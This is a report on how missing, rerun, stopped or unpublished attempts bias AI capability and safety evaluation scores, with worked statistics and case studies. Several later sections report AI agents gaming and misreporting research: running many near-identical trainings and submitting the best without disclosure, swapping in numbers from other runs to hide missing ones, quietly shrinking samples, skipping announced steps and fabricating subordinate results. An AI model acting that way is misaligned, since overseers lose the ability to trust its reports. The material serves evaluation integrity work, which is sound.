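| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

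The two large gains differed widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 tasks. The models could also submit several answers, and in half of the tests they received feedback from the harness on whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. AISI's cybersecurity tests also showed models when they had succeeded, which is realistic for hacking because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

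Cutting the budget to 1 million tokens on the two software benchmarks could lower measured performance a lot, even though raising it above the typical level brings only small gains. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The typical budgets in the table are already generous, so most of that gain comes before the table's comparison begins. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

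AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. If so, cutting the token budget would lower scores on hacking evaluations more than on most others. Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may hide much of what its successor can do.

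Time limits can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the command-line benchmark, had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but most of that gap disappeared with up to 32 times the normal time limit. This suggests that the slower harness had needed more time rather than a more capable model.

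### Are most losses harmless?

Evaluators arguably needn't worry much about ordinary losses, because many are tiny. *SkillsBench* (2026), a capability benchmark that tests whether prepared instructions help AI agents, had no scored result for 78 of 9,396 attempts and counted them as zero. If all 78 had succeeded, the overall success rate would have been only 0.8 points higher, while the instructions made a difference of 16 points.

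Some larger losses also seem to distort results very little. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, dropped 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard because their results were incomplete, after finding no link between incomplete results and the models' size, publication date or overall performance. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark of professional work, attempts that reached the five-hour limit averaged 20.7 points and the others 33.2, but only 3.8% of attempts reached the limit, so dropping them would have raised the overall average by just half a point.

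Anthropic's experiment with memory limits is probably the best evidence for this view, because it found that most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. But this supports counting crashed attempts as failures, not dropping them. If they would all have failed, dropping them at Anthropic's 5.8% error rate would raise a true score of 60% to 63.7%. Dropping them would be correct if the crashes were unrelated to success, and counting them as failures would then lower the 60% to 56.5%. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the setups match, and both of these errors are larger than that.

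The finding also concerns only one cause of loss, memory, on one capability benchmark. The results are much less reassuring when a model loses attempts because it reasons for a long time. In the ARC Prize test, the models could apparently have solved nearly half of the missing puzzles, so neither rule came close to the right score. In *Puzzling-Bench*, the models failed most of the recovered puzzles, so dropping them had inflated the slow models' scores. A safety evaluation of a new model is more likely to resemble these two cases than *SkillsBench*, because the model may reason for longer than its predecessors and the tasks that matter most are the hardest.

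A modest loss of attempts can change a ranking when it affects only one model. In Sharma and colleagues' final results, Kimi K3 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.0%. The gap is well within the margin of error, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 255 puzzles, while Kimi K3's score leaves out 26 that ended in errors. Kimi K3 would have to solve 14 of those 26 (54%) to match GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved about a quarter of the 12 lost puzzles that the researchers recovered.

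## How do cuts and reruns affect which results are published?

A developer can publish only accurate scores and still mislead readers if those scores aren't a fair sample of the tests it planned. This selection can happen when a team runs short of money, repeats a run, stops one early or chooses what to report.

### What a team drops first

A team that runs out of time or money usually drops the tests it hasn't started and the ones that cost the most. Suppose the team in the invented evaluation had also set aside $15,000 for a simulated attack on a company network, to run the following week. It could have used that money to finish all 1,000 attempts at finding software flaws, which cost $25,000 in total. The first evaluation would then have 100% coverage, but the team would never run the simulated attack, which might well have been the more informative test.

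Outside evaluators are especially vulnerable to delays because they often work in the last days before a release. Axios reports that some of them want to test models during training instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for this because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Testing during training would also prevent delays elsewhere in the project from shortening the testing time.

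Some teams plan the cut in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company used 30 of MLE-bench's 75 data-science competitions, chosen from those that need less than 50 gigabytes and less than ten hours. OpenAI uses the result to help judge whether a model could speed up AI research, so this safety assessment leaves out the longest tasks for every model tested this way. However, OpenAI disclosed the rule, and the rule doesn't depend on any model's score.

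A team can also cut an experiment without picking which parts to keep. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for new materials, was planned with 20 agents but had money for only 16. Before launching any of them, the researchers cut each of two groups to the first eight agents on a sealed list. They lost some precision, but they couldn't have favoured agents that were doing well.

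### Repeating a run because of its result

Repeating crashed runs biases the published score if the team repeats only the runs it dislikes. Suppose the model in the invented evaluation has a true success rate of exactly 20%, the threshold for extra safeguards. By chance, about half of runs will score above the threshold. The team publishes any run that scores below it, but when a run scores above it, the team says there were errors, repeats the run and publishes only the second result. The published score will then be above the threshold only if both runs are, which has a probability of about ½ × ½, or 25%.

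The team would rarely have to invent the errors, because almost every run of 400 attempts contains at least one, even when the error rate is low.

| What the team does | Chance that the published score exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| Publishes the first run | 50% |
| Repeats every run with errors and publishes the second | 50% |
| Repeats only runs above the threshold and publishes the second | 25% |
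| Repeats only runs above the threshold and publishes the average of both | 37.5% |
| Repeats runs above the threshold up to twice and publishes the last | 12.5% |

The second row is unbiased because the team ignores the score when deciding whether to rerun. Lucky and unlucky runs are equally likely to contain errors, so the team repeats both equally often. Averaging the two runs, as in the fourth row, still biases results downward because the team reruns only high scores, which leaves unlucky low scores uncorrected.

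A fixed rule for reruns can fail if errors depend on the result. If working exploits crash the container, for example, the most successful runs will be repeated more often. Repeating only the damaged attempts limits the harm. In the invented evaluation, that would mean making 50 new attempts and keeping the 350 usable ones.

Selective reruns are hard to spot from the scores because, with 350 attempts per run, they lower the average published score by less than one point for a model at the threshold. They also make a model that is over the threshold more likely to get a published score below it. For a model with a true rate of 22%, the chance of this is about 17% with a single run and 31% with selective reruns.

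Coding agents' scores vary by chance, so researchers who select for high scores may be selecting partly for luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which describes an evaluation kit for small coding agents, measured a standard deviation of about 1.56 tasks on a 58-task test, or 2.7 percentage points, across runs that differed only by chance. The same project selected three modified versions of one agent that had come first in small screening tests. On new tasks, their scores differed from the original's by −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the largest gain did not pass the project's statistical test.

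One extra run rarely settles a close comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), another capability study, estimates that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version. The study also found that the highest-scoring runs broke the rules more often than other runs. A team that publishes its best run may therefore be selecting for cheating as well as luck.

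### Stopping when the answer looks settled

Watching the score during a run creates a similar problem. Suppose the team plans 400 attempts, checks the score after every 100, and stops as soon as it is below the threshold. If the model's true rate is exactly at the threshold, the published score will exceed it only if the running score is above it at all four checks. For n evenly spaced checks, the chance of that is approximately:

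(2n)! / (n! × n! × 4ⁿ)

This gives 50% for one check, 37.5% for two, 27% for four and 18% for ten. The team has not repeated or discarded anything, and it has saved money.

Whether early stopping does harm depends on the question. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can break into a network at all can stop at the first confirmed success, because later failures won't change the answer, but they can't stop after the first few failures with the same confidence. A team looking for rare deception also can't stop after 200 clean attempts just because the model seems honest.

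OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive setting of its April 2026 model GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI skipped its capture-the-flag test for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it. This cut was harmless, since a stronger setting could hardly have raised a score already near the maximum.

*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes saving money on each attempt by predicting from its early steps whether the agent will succeed. The researchers train the predictor on other agents' attempts and test it on an agent left out of the training data. This may be reasonable for capability rankings. In a safety evaluation, however, a new model might start out like its predecessors but recover from mistakes that would have made them fail. A predictor trained on the older models could predict failure for attempts that were about to succeed.

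Researchers can look at interim results honestly if they decide beforehand how they will act on them. In the materials study, the plan was to add four agents if the p-value of the main comparison fell between 0.05 and 0.25. Testing again after adding agents makes a false positive more likely unless the analysis corrects for it, but readers know about the second test and can allow for it.

### Leaving an evaluation out of the report

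The largest gaps in published results are models with no safety score at all. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters, the firm could match published safety results to only 31 of the models. For nine of those, the result was available by launch. These figures don't show how many evaluations were cancelled, because the companies may have tested other models privately or never planned to test them.

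OpenAI's system cards contain a better-documented case, in which the company dropped two tests after poor results. The two, called Anti-Scheming and Memory, belong to a set of tests that measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse on both than GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI staff read some transcripts and concluded that much of the decline probably came from faulty grading, though for Memory they couldn't fully rule out a real problem. OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had better versions. The GPT-5.5 card omits them and reports that the model's average is comparable to those of other GPT-5 models.

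The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI describes manual reviews of the two tests with worse results and none of the Impossible Tasks group, where the result had improved. A team that looks for faults only in bad results will remove the flawed tests that make its model look dangerous and keep the flawed tests that make it look safe. The remaining set would be biased even if each removal were justified.

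OpenAI handled another bad result more transparently. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It left the score in the table and added a note explaining it.

Omissions can make a model look riskier as well as safer. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI cited "infra issues" for leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex's MLE-bench score and reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did much better than the remaining models. GPT-5.3-Codex had beaten GPT-5.4 Thinking on two cybersecurity tests in the same card. Including its MLE-bench score might have made the new model's advance in data science look smaller.

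### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a much more expensive version, GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. A blog post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art), argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including some biological research. OpenAI had published capability scores for Pro, such as 89.3% on a web-browsing benchmark where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.0%, but the post reported finding no safety results.

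They had noticed the gap by accident. While preparing to evaluate another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking by mistake. Pro did noticeably better, and they found that it had no system card either. The introduction to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, names only the Instant and Thinking versions.

After readers responded, the authors added two corrections. The practice went back at least to o3-pro, and other people had already criticised it. Pro was also probably not a separate model. It appeared to be the Thinking model set to work on several lines of reasoning in parallel, so the authors conceded that "SOTA system" might be a better description than "SOTA model".

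The second correction considerably weakens the original claim. If Pro is the Thinking model with more computing power, readers can learn a good deal about Pro from the published tests of Thinking's behaviour. OpenAI had made this argument for GPT-5, calling the Thinking results "strong proxies" for the Pro setting. It still tested GPT-5's Pro setting on biology, because extra computing can raise scores and the model was near the "High" threshold in that area.

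The authors stood by their recommendations, arguing that the system to test is the one people can buy, and that OpenAI itself treats GPT-5.4 Pro as more capable, with a higher price and its own listing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* confirms that customers could select it under a separate name, gpt-5.4-pro. The authors added that outsiders couldn't check whether GPT-5.4 Pro was close enough to a threshold to need its own tests.

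OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the post directly. Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, it restated its policy in the GPT-5.5 card: the main model's safety results generally stand in for Pro, and the company tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. This time it published several Pro results. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, leaving refusals aside, and Pro scored 81.67%. On a biochemistry test, the results were:

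| Model | Score | Gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30.97% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.32% | 1.35 points |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.26% | 8.29 points |

On this test, switching to Pro raised the score much more than moving to the next model did. Neither gain came near the 30% jump that OpenAI had set as its threshold for further investigation, and OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards for biology. The main model's score can noticeably understate what Pro can do, but in these cases the difference didn't change the decision.

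The same reasoning narrows the concern about GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity, so a higher Pro score in those areas could have mattered only if it approached "Critical". The missing results mattered more for AI research, where OpenAI had ruled out High based on the Thinking model alone. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro, but not that nobody tested it. The authors acknowledged this, though they said they would bet that Pro wasn't tested as thoroughly as Thinking. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

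Neither side says that OpenAI skipped the tests to save money. Cost comes up in the post only as the main obstacle for outsiders who might want to run such tests.

### Honest triage or self-interest?

Most of these decisions have an innocent explanation. A team with a week left has to choose what to run, and it can reasonably skip a saturated test, rely on results from a closely related model or postpone an evaluation whose grader is broken. Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 can be explained the same way, because a rushed assessment might have been worse than none.

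People may also make these choices with a preferred answer in mind. A developer gains from high scores on tests that customers care about and from low scores on tests where a high score would trigger safeguards or a delay. Outside evaluators also have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, because they depend on developers' goodwill for access. Chan spoke to Axios about this pressure in general, not about a case in which an evaluator buried a result. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI could also benefit from alarming findings.

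Self-interest can affect which results are published without anyone lying. An engineer who sees a surprisingly high hacking score will look for a bug and probably find one, but may not look as hard at a reassuring score. This feels like diligence to the engineer, but it produces the same pattern as deliberate selection.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many points at which researchers can make such choices. They can vary the number of samples, give one condition more tokens or time, remove runs by criteria they made up afterwards, or report only the conditions that support their hypothesis. Each of these can also be a legitimate response to a problem. Whether a choice is legitimate usually depends on whether the researchers had seen the result before making it, which a published score doesn't show.

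System cards seldom include when a developer dropped a test or what the results would have shown. OpenAI, for example, attributes six missing CVE-Bench tasks to "infrastructure challenges" without giving either detail. Even a disclosed decision can be hard to date. On 24 April 2026, a day after publishing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI revised the section of the GPT-5.4 card about the two dropped monitoring tests, so readers can't tell from the current version what the company had announced in March.

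A dated plan shows what researchers decided before running a study, even if they later depart from it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), a simulation study, registered a plan for 30 repeats of each of five conditions, with a fallback to 15 if costs ran over. The researchers completed nine. They also switched to a different model and doubled the length of each simulation. Readers could still question these changes, which went well beyond the fallback, but they can check the plan to see exactly what changed.

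### When an AI agent runs the experiments

AI agents can now plan experiments, run them and write up the results, so they can also drop a condition or shrink a sample without telling anyone. A similar change by an agent was partly responsible for the $6,000 mistake that led to the GPT-5.4 Pro dispute. According to the post's acknowledgements, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the Pro version instead of Thinking.

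No one seems to have measured how often agents disclose skipped conditions or reduced samples. The nearest data come from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a capability benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 120 failed to meet at least one requirement for the method or protocol. A skipped condition could cause such a failure, but so could many other things, and the count doesn't distinguish papers that disclosed the shortfall from papers that hid it.

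Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the benchmark's integrity check, and that count is uncertain because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. An agent can conceal a missing run by reporting a real number from another run in its place, and a check that only looks for the number somewhere in the files will usually pass it.

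Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a project called InnovationEval, in which agents selected their results by doing many nearly identical training runs and submitting the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts showed that they knew what they were doing. Without the selection that went beyond what the rules allowed, little of their claimed improvement remained.

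Agents can also shrink a sample for reasons that sound helpful. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, reports that one agent changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which happened to improve its results. In early experiments, the agent often announced a full evaluation and then skipped steps. After the researchers told it to keep its promises, it either did the work or said at the start what it would defer. This evidence is anecdotal, but the fix was simple.

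More encouragingly, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two projects in detail and found no significant cheating. The agents tended to make bold claims at first, then withdraw them in favour of negative results. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case before the final draft.

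## How can evaluators plan for losses and analyse what remains?

The team in the invented evaluation learned how much each attempt would actually cost only shortly before launch, when it could do little except make cuts. Evaluators can avoid some of these losses by measuring costs earlier and deciding in advance how to respond to overruns and crashes. If they still lose results, they can estimate the score in several ways, but each depends on an assumption about the missing attempts.

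### Before the launch

A pilot is a small trial run, ideally on the final model and in the final harness, that measures how many tokens an attempt uses. A handful of attempts is too few because costs vary so much between them. If the standard deviation of the cost is as large as the average, an estimate of the average from 25 attempts is typically off by 20%, and one from 100 attempts by 10%. In the invented evaluation, 25 attempts would cost $625. The team should draw them at random from all 100 tasks, because a pilot on easy tasks would underestimate the cost. It should also budget in both tokens and dollars, since prices can change, as o3-preview's did.

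Evaluators can also use the pilot to check that the harness is saving run state. In its guide to Hawk, its software for running evaluations, METR warns that this feature can fail silently and advises testing it on a short run before relying on it for several days. In Inspect, a failed save produces only a warning by default, but UK AISI provides a setting that ends the attempt after a chosen number of failed saves in a row. Inspect also restores the count of tokens already used, so a resumed attempt doesn't get a fresh token budget. But files saved by older versions resume with the count at zero, which would give interrupted attempts more tokens than uninterrupted ones.

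The team also needs a reserve for repeating failed attempts, and it may have to be large. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a capability benchmark in which agents make programs run faster, eight agents made three scored attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 768 in total. Another 349 attempts ended in faults, including 215 failed connections to the model and 108 cancellations by the infrastructure. That is about 45 faults for every 100 scored attempts. The extra cost was probably lower than 45%, because the researchers could continue some interrupted attempts instead of restarting them.

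If a share q of attempts fails, a team needs about N / (1 − q) launches to get N usable attempts. In the invented evaluation, the budget covered 400 launches and one attempt in eight failed. If the team had planned three attempts per task, it would have needed about 343 launches to complete all 300, leaving roughly $1,400 unspent. It would have had 50 fewer usable attempts than it actually got, but the same number for every task, even if some tasks crashed more often than others.

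If the reserve runs out too, a written order of cuts keeps people from choosing what to drop under pressure or after seeing scores. The team could reduce repeats first, then drop randomly chosen tasks within each kind of software flaw, and cut the hardest tasks last. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) suggests ranking scenarios by the harm a failure would do, then choosing each attempt using that ranking and the failures seen so far. In a replay of 824 recorded attempts at 70 customer-service scenarios, this method found five times as much per dollar and cut the share of the budget spent on scenarios that never fail from 34% to 2.8%. The advantage shrank as the budget approached the full size of the evaluation. The method deliberately oversamples failures, so it is good for finding problems but can't give their average frequency without a correction.

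The order in which the harness runs tasks determines which results evaluators have if the run stops early. Huang and Shen (2026) warn in *ParEvalLayer* that running cheap tasks first can leave evaluators with only a narrow slice of a benchmark. A random order avoids this. Attempting every task once before attempting any a second time also means that a run stopped halfway still covers all the tasks. Inspect can shuffle tasks but doesn't do so by default. When money runs out, the team should stop launching attempts but let those under way finish. Long attempts are overrepresented among those under way at any moment, so killing them would bias even a randomly ordered run.

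### One rule for repeats

Evaluators should state in the plan which failures justify a repeat, because repeating only unwelcome results biases the score. *Async-RBench* (2026), a capability benchmark with 600 planned attempts per agent in each of two modes, allows a repeat only if a documented infrastructure fault prevents the attempt from being scored. The task, model and settings must stay the same. A low score never justifies a repeat. Each planned attempt contributes exactly one valid score, so researchers cannot pick the best of several.

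*Accelerate Bench* ended up with 65 more valid attempts than it needed. It kept the three most recent for each agent and task, whatever their scores.

The rule also has to specify when a broken machine counts as the agent's fault. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage computer infrastructure, repeats any attempt that fails before the agent starts work and scores any that fails later, so an agent can't earn another try by breaking its own environment. If the damage stops the grader from running, the attempt scores zero. This is reasonable for comparing infrastructure agents, but it would be dangerous in a hacking evaluation, where a working exploit might have crashed the machine. A person should read the transcripts of such attempts before anyone decides how to count them.

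A limit on errors keeps a broken connection from using up the whole reserve. According to AISI, evaluators can set Inspect to fail a run as soon as more than a chosen share of attempts, such as 10%, have errors.

### Calibrating time and memory

Evaluators can prevent many crashes and timeouts by giving each task enough resources. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, task contributors set the limits based on their own use, and some limits were so tight that even the reference solution reached them. In version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised these limits to at least roughly 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This ensures that at least one solution fits, but a model may take a different route that needs more memory or time.

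Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead based its resource limits on how models behaved. Its maintainers used the method from Anthropic's study of memory limits. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looked for a reasonable setting that did not affect the final scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the model's output limit.

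This calibration requires at least one generous run, and it holds only for models that work roughly like the ones in that run. A new model that reasons for twice as long would need another generous run. In a safety evaluation, it also makes sense to keep the results of the generous run, since a determined attacker may have resources to spare.

The maintainers' version numbers also help with planning, because they show how much finished work survives an update. Changes to the tasks or their resources require rerunning the attempts, changes to the grader require regrading saved attempts, and changes to the documentation require no rework.

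### How far a smaller task set can save money

A team that expects to run short can plan a smaller evaluation from the start. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reduced the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of older tests in which a model only answers questions, by up to 200 times with only minor changes to the ranking. Its method tests every model with little computing, then uses more on those near the top. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the usual reduction at 100 to 200 times for these older tests and 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks.

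The agent figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which tested the method, mentioned earlier, of keeping only tasks of middling difficulty. The method preserved rankings well on seven capability benchmarks but predicted scores less reliably. Even with the best way of choosing tasks, a small set predicted 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest test but only 54% in the hardest. Ndzomga calls the method inappropriate for absolute claims about capability, so evaluators can't rely on it to tell whether an agent has crossed a threshold. The method also needs full results from five to ten earlier agents. A large jump in capability, which is usually what safety evaluators are testing for, calls for a new full run.

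No fixed fraction of tasks is safe even for comparisons. Huang and Shen replayed finished capability benchmarks as though each had stopped early, and checked when the partial results gave the same verdict on two agents as the full results. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reports that with a quarter of SWE-bench Lite's tasks, the verdicts were reliable enough, but 56% of comparisons had no verdict. When the question was whether one agent led by more than 10 points, rather than by any amount, 35% of the tasks were enough.

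A team can also keep every task but run fewer repeats. AISI's free tool optstop stops testing a question, or a whole group of questions, once the estimate is precise enough. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tried it on nine evaluations of about 200 questions with ten repeats each. Using the tool would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average. These evaluations tested question answering and writing, and the savings would be smaller if fewer than ten repeats were planned.

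Pilditch set optstop to treat an estimate as precise once its range of plausible values was less than 5 points wide. That is too wide for rare behaviour, since a range from 0% to 4% could describe either a harmless model or one that deceives users thousands of times a day. Optstop therefore requires a range five times narrower when the success rate appears to be below 1%. None of the nine main tests had a rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests starting cautiously by running the evaluation in full while the tool records where it would have stopped.

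### What repeats add

A simple formula shows why cutting repeats and cutting tasks have such different effects. For n tasks with k attempts each:

variance of the average score = between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (n × k)

The between-task variance measures how much the model's success rate varies between tasks, and the within-task variance measures how much luck affects repeated attempts at the same task. The square root of the total of the two terms is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula and points out that more repeats stop helping once the within-task term is much smaller than the between-task term.

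The table assumes a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10.

| Plan | Attempts | Between-task term | Within-task term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks × 10 | 1,000 | 0.00150 | 0.00010 | 4.0 points |
| 100 tasks × 4 | 400 | 0.00150 | 0.00025 | 4.2 points |
| 40 tasks × 10 | 400 | 0.00375 | 0.00025 | 6.3 points |
| 400 tasks × 1 | 400 | 0.00038 | 0.00025 | 2.5 points |

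Cutting repeats from ten to four removes 60% of the attempts and adds only 0.2 points to the standard error. Cutting the number of tasks to 40 instead saves the same amount of money but adds 2.3 points. If the team has 400 good tasks, the plan in the last row is the best for measuring the average.

These figures treat the tasks as a sample from a wider range, such as all the software flaws an attacker might look for. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions can ignore the between-task part. If the developer's threshold refers only to these 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.0 point with ten repeats and 1.6 with four. With ten repeats of 40 randomly chosen tasks, it is still about 5 points, because the score on the other 60 has to be estimated. The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that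 allowing for groups of related questions could triple the standard error, and the same could happen with hacking tasks built around the same few programs.

A within-task variance of 0.10 appears realistic. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by running all 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11.

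In that study, the highest and lowest of the ten scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' randomness to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with a plan to "search" in one run and to "check" in the other. The model looked for the faulty code in a different place in each run and fixed it in only one. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

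Running each task fewer times barely affects the average score, but it makes the model's reliability harder to see. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does one that solves every task half the time. With one attempt per task, evaluators can't tell the two apart. One of the agents in the SWE-bench study solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 15.5% figure for a user who needs the agent to work every time.

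*AgentLens* (2026), a capability benchmark for coding agents, found the same contrast across five runs of one agent. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but in 16 of the 32 scenarios the agent passed some runs and failed others. Four attempts per task are too few to detect this instability reliably, because a model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. With ten attempts, the chance is 11%.

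### When results are already missing

Evaluators have six main options once attempts are missing. The last column applies each option to the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard tasks, in which the true score was 66% and crashes removed half of the hard attempts.

| Method | Assumption it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop lost attempts | They would have succeeded as often as the usable ones | 74% |
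| Score them as failures | They would all have failed | 57% |
| Repeat them | The model and settings are unchanged, and scores don't affect what gets repeated | About 66% |
| Compare models on shared tasks only | The shared tasks represent the difference between the models fairly | No score for one model |
| Reweight | Within each known group, lost attempts resemble usable ones | 66% |
| Impute | A statistical model can predict the lost results from the recorded ones | Depends on the model |

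Software may apply one of the first two by default. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unreadable grade. Inspect normally drops the last two and reports 1/2. If the error happened while the model was working and evaluators have set Inspect to score such attempts, it can report 1/3. Repeated attempts at a task can hide a loss completely. If one attempt is correct and Inspect can't score the other, the default average for that task is 100%, and the task counts as scored. Evaluators therefore need to count lost attempts before any averaging.

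Dropping results that can't be scored can bias a comparison even when each model loses a similar number. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a capability benchmark for building web applications, drops such results and justifies this by saying that the number doesn't differ greatly between models. But two models can each lose ten results, one on its easiest tasks and the other on its hardest. *ETA* (2026), a study of agents for embodied tasks such as a robot's, describes a more careful rule. If the plan was to count every launched attempt, spoiled attempts stay in the main score, and the score without them serves only as a diagnostic.

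Scoring lost tasks as failures does little harm to a comparison when both systems lose the same tasks. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a capability study, the tests for the same five tasks timed out for both systems compared. The researchers counted all five as failures, which lowers both scores but leaves the gap between them nearly unchanged. This method would not be acceptable for deciding whether a system meets a threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

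Comparing models only on tasks that both completed also cancels out much of the luck in the choice of tasks, if the same tasks are hard for both. Miller shows that this can reduce the variance of the difference between their scores by a third in a typical case. *Async-RBench* and *ETA* both leave out the whole pair when one side of a comparison is invalid. But crashes tend to remove long, hard tasks, so the remaining tasks may be those on which a new model has the smallest lead.

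Reweighting gives each group of tasks its planned share of the score. In the example, the model solved 90% of the usable easy attempts and 30% of the hard ones, so the estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, which matches the true score. Reweighting fails if success causes the loss. In the variant where crashes removed 10 of the model's 12 successes on hard tasks, reweighting gives 58%, which is further from the true score than the 69% from dropping the lost attempts.

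Reweighting across different kinds of evidence is even riskier. *VAHBench* (2026) tests agents that make long videos. It combines a completeness measure with several quality measures and spreads the weight over whichever are available. In its worked example, a video scores 64 with two quality measures and 80 with none. The benchmark's documentation warns that such scores aren't equally complete.

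Imputation replaces missing results with predictions, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* tested several such methods by deleting results from tables of model scores. The estimates got worse as more results were deleted. When the deletions followed a complicated pattern, one widely used program couldn't produce an estimate.

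Sometimes it is better to leave a gap in the results. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) tried to recompute conclusions from published evaluations and found one in which a Gemini model's run on 78 tasks had been interrupted. The study left the missing results blank, because counting them as zero would invent failures and excluding the model would change which models were compared. A new run couldn't restore the old result either, since the models and tools had changed.

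### Bounds that need no assumption

Evaluators can also work out the lowest and highest scores that the missing results allow. Suppose a team plans one attempt at each of 100 tasks, but only 80 attempts finish, and the model solves 36 of those tasks. Its score on the finished tasks is 45%. Its score on all 100 would be 36% if it had failed the 20 lost tasks and 56% if it had solved them. The range is always as wide as the share of attempts lost, here 20 percentage points. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) attributes this kind of worst-case bound to the economist Charles Manski.

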